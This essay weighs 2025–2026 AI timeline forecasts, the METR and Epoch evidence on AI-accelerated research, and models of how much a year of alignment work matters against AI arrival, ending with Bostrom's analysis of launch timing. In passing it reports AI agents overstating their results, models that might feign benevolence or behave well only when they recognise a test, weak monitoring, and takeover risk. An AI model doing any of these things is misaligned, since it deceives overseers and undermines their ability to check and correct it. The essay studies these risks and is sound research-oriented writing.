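The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The milestone changes between rows, so only the three middle rows are directly comparable.

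| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

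The first forecast came with a detailed story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Many readers took that year for the group's median. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began to write. By publication his median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but the group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. A timeline with a long tail of late dates often has a median later than its most likely year. Others in the group had later medians, and Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities.

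In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Within three months the forecasts moved earlier again, Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an Automated Coder needed to manage one-year tasks instead of three-year ones, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about where to set the threshold, and with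 a doubling time of four months it moves the date earlier by about half a year.

By August the group's timelines had shortened only slightly, though it trusted them more after adding the new methods. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's own story. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

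Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. His median had recently moved by a year and a half in a single quarter, which is a reason to widen a range of little more than three years. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so an eighteen-month shift in his median is much less surprising.

### The evidence of autumn 2026

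The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

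Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. In December 2025 the group had moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because it expected less help from AI. In November 2026 it moved them to earlier dates because that help had turned out to be large. It now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI good enough that a company would prefer a wholly automated research staff to the best human researchers working without AI. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its main model, once fitted to METR's figures, gave February 2027. The members put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. All these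 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the group wants such a slowdown.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds is the old question about Good's intelligence explosion. A single measurement of a doubled pace cannot settle this, because a one-time doubling and compounding acceleration look the same at first.

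The doubled pace may also have a more ordinary cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The 2024 change came with "reasoning" models, which companies train by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the best score on its index of model ability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. If Anthropic merely adopted the same training later, its pace would double once, with no guarantee that it would double again.

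Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, the task it is first trained on. OpenAI published this figure for thirteen models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The recent rate is about seven times the older one.

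gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, called the METR plot "clickbaity" and offered a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may simply have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and used computing power that had been waiting. In that case the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, and the next year or so of data should show whether it does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A sevenfold change in the fall of loss therefore does not mean that AI is becoming useful seven times faster.

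Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method, the ability that a Superhuman AI Researcher would need most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents for a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results. The test covers only one invention, and a human researcher asked to match a particular success on demand might fail too, so it is weak evidence about how often AI could find other useful methods.

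METR's result and Epoch AI's can both be right. A company can double its pace with agents that write code and run experiments, while people still supply most of the new ideas. Today's speed-up would then continue while there is routine work left to automate, and further gains would depend on the ability that the agents mostly lacked in October. The November forecasts depend on AI acquiring that ability within about a year. AI has sometimes closed such gaps quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recalled in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. On a larger set of the group's real work in October 2026, the two best models scored 65 per cent on average.

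Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the starkest warning of the month when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano also thought a takeover possible within six to twelve months. Someone could put the chance of a takeover within three years at one in four, call that risk high, and still expect no takeover in that time, so a warning like this is not a median forecast. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worried that some people were overreacting. He added that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier.

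### The case for a longer wait

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for slow change. They separate inventing a method from making useful products and from the slow work of changing how people and organisations operate. Electric power took decades to transform factories because owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around it. Self-driving cars have spread slowly because developers learn about rare accidents only by driving, which they cannot safely rush. On this view, a new model can be astonishing in the laboratory while its effects on the world take decades.

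Benchmark results do little to refute this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk Magazine article that the AI Futures Project lists under November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor already agreed with their opponents that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon. So their answer to the high scores of 2026 is that they expected them, and that high scores are not the same as economic effects. Hong and colleagues similarly observe that AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark results.

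METR's findings at Anthropic are harder to fit into this account. A company that builds AI to speed up AI research can use it immediately, without waiting for hospitals or regulators to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a single company from building something very dangerous. Defenders of the account can reply that METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers. But the original argument was attractive because its defenders could accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect a slow transformation, and this reply partly loses that advantage because it depends on what AI can do.

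Toby Ord gives other reasons for expecting a longer wait in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July. He thinks self-improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His view depends largely on whether researchers can reach advanced AI through many small adjustments, each tested against the last, or need rare new ideas like those that started the field of neural networks. He thinks current models may be able to make the small adjustments, but he is not yet convinced that they can produce the new ideas.

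Ord also compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still be a poor choice to run Apple, because it would lack experience, relationships and a feel for the company's culture. He thinks it might take anywhere from six months to twenty years before it could work at a senior level, depending on the job. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He chose that milestone because he regards it as the deadline for alignment, and his median date for it is 2038.

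Ord gave this forecast before most of the autumn's evidence appeared. In September, as Live Science reported, some 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had argued in July that a proof answers a question people have posed, and that AI might still be unable to tell which questions are worth asking. The September result doesn't refute that argument, but it makes "many small adjustments" look more powerful.

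### Treating a distribution as a date

Ord lists fourteen mistakes people make about timelines. The one that harms planning most is to take a wide distribution, pick one date from it, and act as if that date were certain. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months, and he would not be surprised if it came well after 2038.

Suppose a planner shares his median of 2038 and is choosing between two alignment programmes, one that finishes in 2037 and one that finishes in 2039. If the planner treats 2038 as the date AI will arrive, the first programme seems certain to succeed and the second seems worthless. On a wide distribution, both have roughly an even chance of finishing in time, and the two-year delay may change the odds by only a few percentage points. Treating the median as a fixed date can also hide a risk, because the planner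 would see nothing wrong with waiting until 2030 to start the first programme if it took seven years, even though AI might arrive before then.

Ord warns against the error in both directions. Someone who is sure of an early date may assume that the present American government will still be in power when AI arrives, and may give up principles to please it or whichever company is in the lead. If the date is in the late 2030s, several presidents will have held office by then. A European AI project makes no sense if AI is two years away, but may be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. He thinks it is reasonable to pick one horizon to work on, as long as the person remembers that it is a bet and that others should bet differently.

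### 2034

Thirty years after the 2004 appeal is 2034. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo gave less than a 10 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would take that long. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave an 80 per cent chance of one by January 2035. Lifland's median was 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that there would still be none in late 2070. The institute's supporters had in mind smarter-than-human intelligence, which is a higher bar than an Automated Coder, so 2034 looks less late for that milestone. Ord's transformative AI is closer to it, and 2034 is four years before the median for that. The thirty-year figure is therefore well within the range of current opinion, though later than the people with the shortest timelines expect.

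A near hit would be only weak evidence that the reasoning behind the figure was sound. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2034. A year picked at random from 2010 to 2099 would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling within five years of that date. If a forecaster with real insight would come that close half the time, a near hit multiplies the odds of insight by about four. A one-in-ten chance that the forecaster had insight would then rise to about three in ten. Even that is too high, because the institute's circle had also named 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2020, and each additional date raises the chance that one will be close by luck.

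AI also did not arrive by the route Yudkowsky expected. He planned to design a mind from theory, but the models of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of text using huge numbers of chips. That makes Vinge's and Moravec's reliance on hardware look better than Yudkowsky's reasons for moving his date forward. But it does not support the particular number of years, which depended on guesses about the brain that could easily have been a hundred times too high or too low.

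The first premise is only that smarter-than-human AI was decades away at most, so it can hold even if the forecast date was wrong. The forecasts and measurements of 2026 support it much better than they support Aaronson's estimate of centuries, although nobody has yet built an AI that meets the 2004 definition beyond dispute. If one appears in 2028, the thirty-year forecast will have been six years too late, which is a good result for a forecast made so far ahead. But Yudkowsky refused to do a doctorate because losing the six years it would take might prove decisive, so even a forecast this good would not have been precise enough for him to know whether he had time for one.

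## What one year more or less is worth

It is possible to estimate how much one year more or less would change the chance of solving alignment in time, even with only a rough idea of the deadline. Someone walking to the station can likewise estimate how much a five-minute stop adds to the chance of missing the train without knowing exactly when it leaves. The inputs to the alignment estimate are mostly guesses, but the calculation helps identify which of them matter to the result.

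### A race between two dates

Let *A* be the date on which dangerous AI arrives and *S* the date on which a working alignment method is ready. Alignment succeeds if *S* comes before *A*. Losing a year of safety work makes *S* a year later, which changes the outcome only if the method would otherwise have been ready less than a year before the AI. The lost year therefore lowers the chance of success by the probability of that case. A small delay lowers it by roughly the length of the delay times the probability density of *A* − *S* at zero.

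If the two dates are independent and both follow bell curves, the gap between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The figures in this table are illustrations, not forecasts, though thirty years was the figure in 2004 and four years is close to some forecasts from 2026.

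| AI arrives in (standard deviation) | Method ready in (standard deviation) | Chance of success | After one lost year | After five lost years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (12) | 35 years (12) | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| 30 years (12) | 70 years (12) | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 years (2) | 9 years (3) | 8.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

If the alignment method is expected five years after AI, and AI is thirty years away, losing five years changes the outcome in about one in ten possible futures. In the others, alignment would be solved in time despite the delay or would fail even without it.

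When the method is due forty years after AI, losing the same five years cuts the chance of success by more than half, but that is a fall of only half a percentage point, a twentieth of the fall from 38 to 28 per cent. Half a point still matters a good deal if failure would kill eight billion people, since it amounts to some forty million expected deaths. But recovering five years would leave failure almost certain, so anyone who believed these figures should look for something that could move one of the dates by decades. The effect of a few years is also small when alignment is far ahead. If the method were due forty years before AI, losing five years would lower the chance of success from 99 to 98 per cent.

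A year therefore matters much only when the two expected dates are close, and how much it matters then depends on how precisely the dates are known. Even if both dates have the same mean, losing a year lowers the chance of solving alignment in time by only about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of the gap in years. That is 2.4 percentage points with the wide spreads in the first two rows of the table, and 11 points with the narrow ones in the last. Someone who knows very little about either date can't also expect one particular year to decide the outcome. The institute's supporters in 2004 had good reason to be that unsure.

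A year's delay to AI is worth exactly as much as finishing the method a year sooner, because both widen the gap by one year. With AI four years away, either one raises the chance of success from 8 to 13 per cent, and five such years raise it to 50. The later years in that series are worth more than the earlier ones: the first adds 5 percentage points and the fifth adds 11, because each year brings the dates closer to a tie. A delay that stops after one year therefore gives up the most valuable part. (None of this counts what people lose by waiting for the benefits of AI.)

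A year also matters more in some futures than in others. With AI expected in four years and the alignment method in nine, a near tie between them is most likely to happen about five and a half years from now, with AI somewhat late and alignment very early. People who want to affect the outcome should give extra weight to those futures, even though they expect AI sooner. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives another reason to consider later dates. If AI comes later, its takeoff will probably be slower, which gives institutions a better chance to respond well. A world that avoids a takeover may then have a better future, so saving it is worth more.

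### If alignment has no finish date

The calculation assumes that alignment work gives no protection until it is finished. It may instead give more protection as it progresses, though it may be hard to tell how much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. People might therefore not recognize a finished method if one appeared.

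A version of the argument without a finish date for alignment needs a rule for how risk falls as work accumulates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 80 per cent if dangerous AI arrived today, and every ten years of alignment work halves it. If AI arrives in thirty years, the risk will be 10 per cent, and losing five of those years raises it to 14. If AI arrives in four years, the risk will be 61 per cent, and losing one year raises it to 65. Under this rule, a lost year always raises the remaining risk by about 7 per cent in relative terms, whenever AI arrives. In percentage points, a lost year adds most to the risk when little work has been done and AI is near, and almost nothing if AI is a century away.

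Believers in gradual progress can plot the chance that AI would go well if it arrived on a given date, and believers in a finish date can plot the chance that the method is ready by then. If the two curves have the same shape, every percentage in the table is the same under both versions. But under gradual progress a lost year does a little harm in every future, while under a finish date it ruins a few futures and does no harm in most. A researcher who must give up a year can take more comfort from the finish-date version, since the year will probably turn out not to have mattered.

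People therefore need to know the shape of the curve, and today's AI systems give conflicting hints about it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but is very worried about future models. If gradual progress on today's models carried over to stronger ones, there would be less to worry about.

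RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, puts about 90 per cent on the claim that current AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, RohanS thinks the same will probably be true of early superintelligences, but still puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10 per cent because of what they might do on the remaining inputs. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written on how to spread safety work over time, disagreed about the size of that risk. Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. This is a good question because a slave may follow orders on nearly every ordinary day and still want to be free.

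Rare failures can also add up. A system that answers a billion requests a day and behaves badly on one in a million will behave badly a thousand times a day. If one such failure could be catastrophic, going from 99 per cent good behaviour to 99.99 per cent might reduce the danger very little, and most of the benefit would come at the end of the work. The gradual curve would then be nearly flat for years and steep at the end, much as it would be if the work had a finish date.

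### Moving one date and not the other

So far *A* and *S* have been independent, as if a funder could bring alignment forward without changing the date of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this aim "differential technological development" in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, explains it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety. It appeals partly because people who disagree about delaying AI can all support it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that postponing superintelligence lowers total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, many of which a superintelligence could reduce. Safety work is worth doing whether or not the risk from AI is that high.

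Research that brings an alignment method closer often brings AI closer too. One commenter on a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, *A note about differential technological development*, gave the example of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise AI on work they can't check unaided. When these methods work well, they often make the AI more capable too. If a project brings the alignment method two years closer and AI one year closer, there is a net gain of one year for alignment. With AI four years away, that raises the chance of success from 8 to 13 per cent.

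Soares had heard researchers defend their work this way and thought that most of it did more harm than good. In his view, such projects usually speed up the kind of alignment research that more people could do later anyway, so *S* does not move, while *A* still comes a year closer and the chance falls from 8 to 5 per cent. The same project can look helpful or harmful depending on which part of the alignment work was going to finish last.

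Some commenters doubted that alignment researchers move *A* much either. One argued that almost all the work that shortens timelines goes into making models bigger, so research into how they work would hardly matter. Another asked Soares for numbers and guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of a strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. If that period is now four years, four more would be worth a percentage point at most. In the table's case with AI four years away, a four-year delay raises the chance of success by 31 points. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but someone who accepts the commenter's should be far less worried about a lost year than someone who accepts the table's.

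Another participant thought the period would probably be negative, because people would build a superintelligence before they understood what was in it. Their example was a superintelligence produced by a genetic algorithm, which Michael Wilson had feared on SL4 in 2004.

The two dates can also be early or late together without either causing the other. If minds are harder to understand than anyone thinks, for example, AI and alignment may both take longer. If AI is expected in thirty years, the alignment method in thirty-five, and the dates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success is 34 per cent. Losing five years reduces it to 20 per cent, a drop of 14 percentage points, compared with 10 or 11 when the dates are independent. The correlation makes the gap between the dates vary less, so the dates are more often close together and each year matters more.

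### Calendar time or labour

Soares's objection depends on the difference between serial and parallel work. Serial work is research whose steps must follow one another, so more people or money cannot shorten it much. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those person-years divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can finish faster. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if the project that does so completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

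The example shows why total labour can mislead, since a project could finish nine-tenths of the work and still leave too little time for the rest. But Soares assumed that alignment would take 25 years and AI would arrive in 26, with no uncertainty about either date. If both dates have a standard deviation of twelve years, losing two years lowers the chance of solving alignment in time from 52 to 48 per cent. The serial argument is a good reason to count calendar years, but not a reason to think that alignment and AI are due at nearly the same time.

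Soares accepts that some alignment work can be done in parallel, especially studying how existing AI systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. But he thinks finding the right concepts is serial work. He compares it to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of reworking the basic ideas. He also says that fields often build up around subtly wrong ideas until a new generation grows up and sees past them. If alignment has to go through three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

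Yudkowsky made a related argument about economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where FAI stands for Friendly AI. He still thought that growth was a huge part of human welfare in ordinary circumstances. But according to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety work depends more on insights that build on one another, while AI work is easier to divide among many people and gains more from raw computing power. Economic growth would therefore speed up AI more than safety. If extra growth brought AI ten years closer and the alignment method only four, alignment would lose six years relative to AI.

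Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky measured how serial alignment research is, and some people disagree with them. A reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to a podcast interview in which Paul Christiano seems to reject the claim. Commenters on Soares's post noted that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that engineers can't divide up a job until someone knows what the job is, and that alignment had not reached that stage.

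Adding researchers can speed up even serial work if they try different approaches. If each researcher follows a separate line of thought that would eventually succeed, after 30 years on average with a standard deviation of six, the fastest of ten should need about 21 years and the fastest of a hundred about 15. A hundred researchers would therefore halve the time without helping one another, although the first ten save nine years and the next ninety save only six. The result is less encouraging if most lines of thought are dead ends, or if everyone needs the same missing idea.

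### Leaving the work until late

The opposite view is that most of the useful work will come near the end, because researchers will then have real systems to study and AI to help them. Bostrom's idea of a "safety windfall" during a pause before deployment is one version of this view. If it is right, losing an early year matters much less. For example, if AGI is ten years away and AI assistants make alignment research ten times faster in the last two years, the first eight years yield eight years' worth of research at today's pace and the last two yield twenty. Losing this year would remove less than 4 per cent of the total, while losing the final year would remove 36 per cent. An extra year just before AGI would likewise add as much research as ten extra years now.

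A year's delay to AI is also worth less than reaching *S* a year sooner if alignment research depends on better AI models. If half of the progress in alignment has to wait for those models, postponing them by a year also postpones *S* by about half a year, so the gap grows by only about half a year. If all of the progress has to wait, the gap doesn't grow at all. A pause is therefore worth more if it begins after researchers have a powerful model to work with and stops only the next one.

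One commenter on Soares's post described how late work could succeed without a complete theory, and called it "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would need rough alignment methods good enough for the AI they already had. They would use that AI to improve the methods in time for the next, stronger one, and then repeat the process. The commenter expected several years between AI at the level of a dull person and AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would leave time for several rounds. The plan works only if the methods are good enough in every round. If there are ten rounds and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. The commenter thought that in practice the plan probably requires an agreement not to build AI stronger than anyone can align.

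Soares doubts that anybody would have time for this. He expects a handful of years at most between the first weak AGI and disaster, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, AI researchers publish their important ideas, computer security is poor, and some people will press on regardless. More researchers would join then, but they would have few years for work that has to be done in sequence.

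AI assistance is the best answer to this objection, because an AI might shorten the serial steps. If one could do a researcher's thinking fifty times faster, it would get through 25 years of serial thought in six months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the corresponding limit on AI research, where running more copies of an AI may help less and less. It also mentions that copies could get around this limit by becoming more intelligent and by developing better judgement about research much faster than people do. The same would be true of alignment research. But an assistant able to replace 25 years of human insight might itself need aligning first, and people would have to trust its answers on a subject they did not yet understand.

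AI also may not help alignment as much as it helps capabilities. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace applied to well-defined tasks, where a score shows whether a change worked. Cotra complains that alignment has no such score that anyone can rely on. AI help could therefore bring *A* forward by years and *S* by months. The late years would then still be the most productive for alignment, but there would be fewer of them.

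Even someone who expects most of the work to come late has reasons to value early work. In an analysis of when to work on existential risk, Ord weighs reasons for and against waiting. Nearsightedness favours waiting, since people far from a problem can't see it clearly and may work on the wrong thing. Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, favours starting early. So do course setting, growing the field and improving one's own abilities, because later work builds on them. He recommends more of this groundwork in the nearer decade. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, builds explicit models that also favour earlier work, other things being equal. Work done this year counts whether AI arrives in five years or fifty, while work planned for 2040 counts only if AI has not arrived by then. Each early researcher also contributes more than a later one if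 the field grows and each addition does less good than the one before.

Losing an early year can matter much more if it also delays a field's growth. Suppose a field starts with one researcher and grows by a fifth every year for 22 years. If that researcher takes the first year off but the field grows as before, it loses under half a per cent of its total work. If the year off also delays the field's growth by a year, the field loses its last and largest year of work, which is 17 per cent of the total and 46 times the first loss.

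### The record since 2004

The closest thing to a test of long serial work is the search for a complete theory of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was seeking that theory in 2004, and twenty-two years later nobody has found it. In 2010 he and his colleagues could point to "theoretical toy systems" such as the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. They hoped that others would extend such models step by step to more realistic cases, and admitted that the institute was too small to do all the research itself.

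The serial view could still be right. If somebody had begun one of Soares's 25-year pieces in 2004, it would finish in 2029, within the range of current forecasts for AI, and any years lost along the way would matter a lot. But the record also fits the view that the work began too early to have the right target. In 2010 the institute's researchers suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which faster hardware would not solve without new insight. They also hoped to make strong guarantees about an AI's motives because computers run code so predictably. The AI of 2026 came largely from data and hardware instead. Its code still runs predictably, but nobody wrote its motives into the code, so a proof about them has no obvious starting point. If the theory was never going to apply to such systems, losing a year of work on it in 2004 delayed *S* by much less than a year.

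The early thinking about what might go wrong has lasted better. The 2010 paper warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, since people would otherwise destroy them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed as one limit of its evidence that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested. Early researchers could describe this danger without knowing how anyone would build the AI, but they could hardly have found a remedy without a model to examine.

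Researchers now have such models and can do much more, as Anthropic's report shows. The company tested training processes designed to produce misaligned models, monitored its staff's use of AI, and had Claude review the risk assessment. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

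Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Alignment training and safeguards contributed less to their confidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

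Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on Anthropic's internal report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. It is therefore one informed judgement about one company's evidence and does not show that alignment training fails. Still, in terms of the two dates, they thought people were safe mainly because *A* had not arrived, and that there was little evidence that *S* had. This counts against taking today's well-behaved models as a sign that late work is already succeeding. It counts less against the view that late work will eventually succeed, because on that view the most productive period may have only just begun.

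Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if alignment is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, the company could fix what it is doing badly. If the problem is well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Someone who holds the first view should put *S* a few years away, where each year is worth a lot, and someone who holds the second should put it so far away that only a very long delay to AI would help.

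Limited capabilities won't protect people for long if models keep getting more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore find it harder to tell when a model is capable enough for its alignment to matter.

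## Whether postponing AI is worth its cost

Delaying AI gives alignment researchers more time, but it also postpones the benefits a safe superintelligence could bring, such as cures for diseases. If someone could choose when AI arrives, whether they should choose a later date would depend largely on whether they count only the people alive today or also the generations that might follow. Bostrom analyzed both cases, in papers published twenty-three years apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

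### Future people and existing people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If future minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ possible lives a second. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

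Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of the opportunity, while extinction wastes all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that, or ten million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a thirty-year delay to AI pays for itself if it lowers existential risk by three millionths of a percentage point. But it has to lower the total risk, including that from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. (*Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all, which is the loss Bostrom considered more important.)

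This reasoning takes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to particular people, in practice those who already exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills people, and the absence of later generations harms no one. Bostrom estimated that if no one then alive would ever benefit from space colonization, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the world's six billion people. That would be a vast disaster, but similar in scale to poverty and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be one important cause among several.

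He added, however, that medicine might learn to stop ageing within the lifetime of people now alive. Technological forecasts are so unreliable, he thought, that nobody should put the chance of this below 1 per cent. Existing people would then have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they lived until the treatment arrived. Anyone who cares only about existing people therefore has to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

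### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom tried to work out whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery, in which the patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

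His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live 40 more years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

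The break-even risk is high mainly because of the 1,400 figure. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, though it would go back up to 93 per cent if life also became ten times as good.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient might put off surgery if a better surgeon were due next month. Delaying AI could likewise make it safer, so Bostrom's second model lets the launch date vary. The model assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and that people die at a constant rate of one in forty per year, which gives an average remaining life of forty years.

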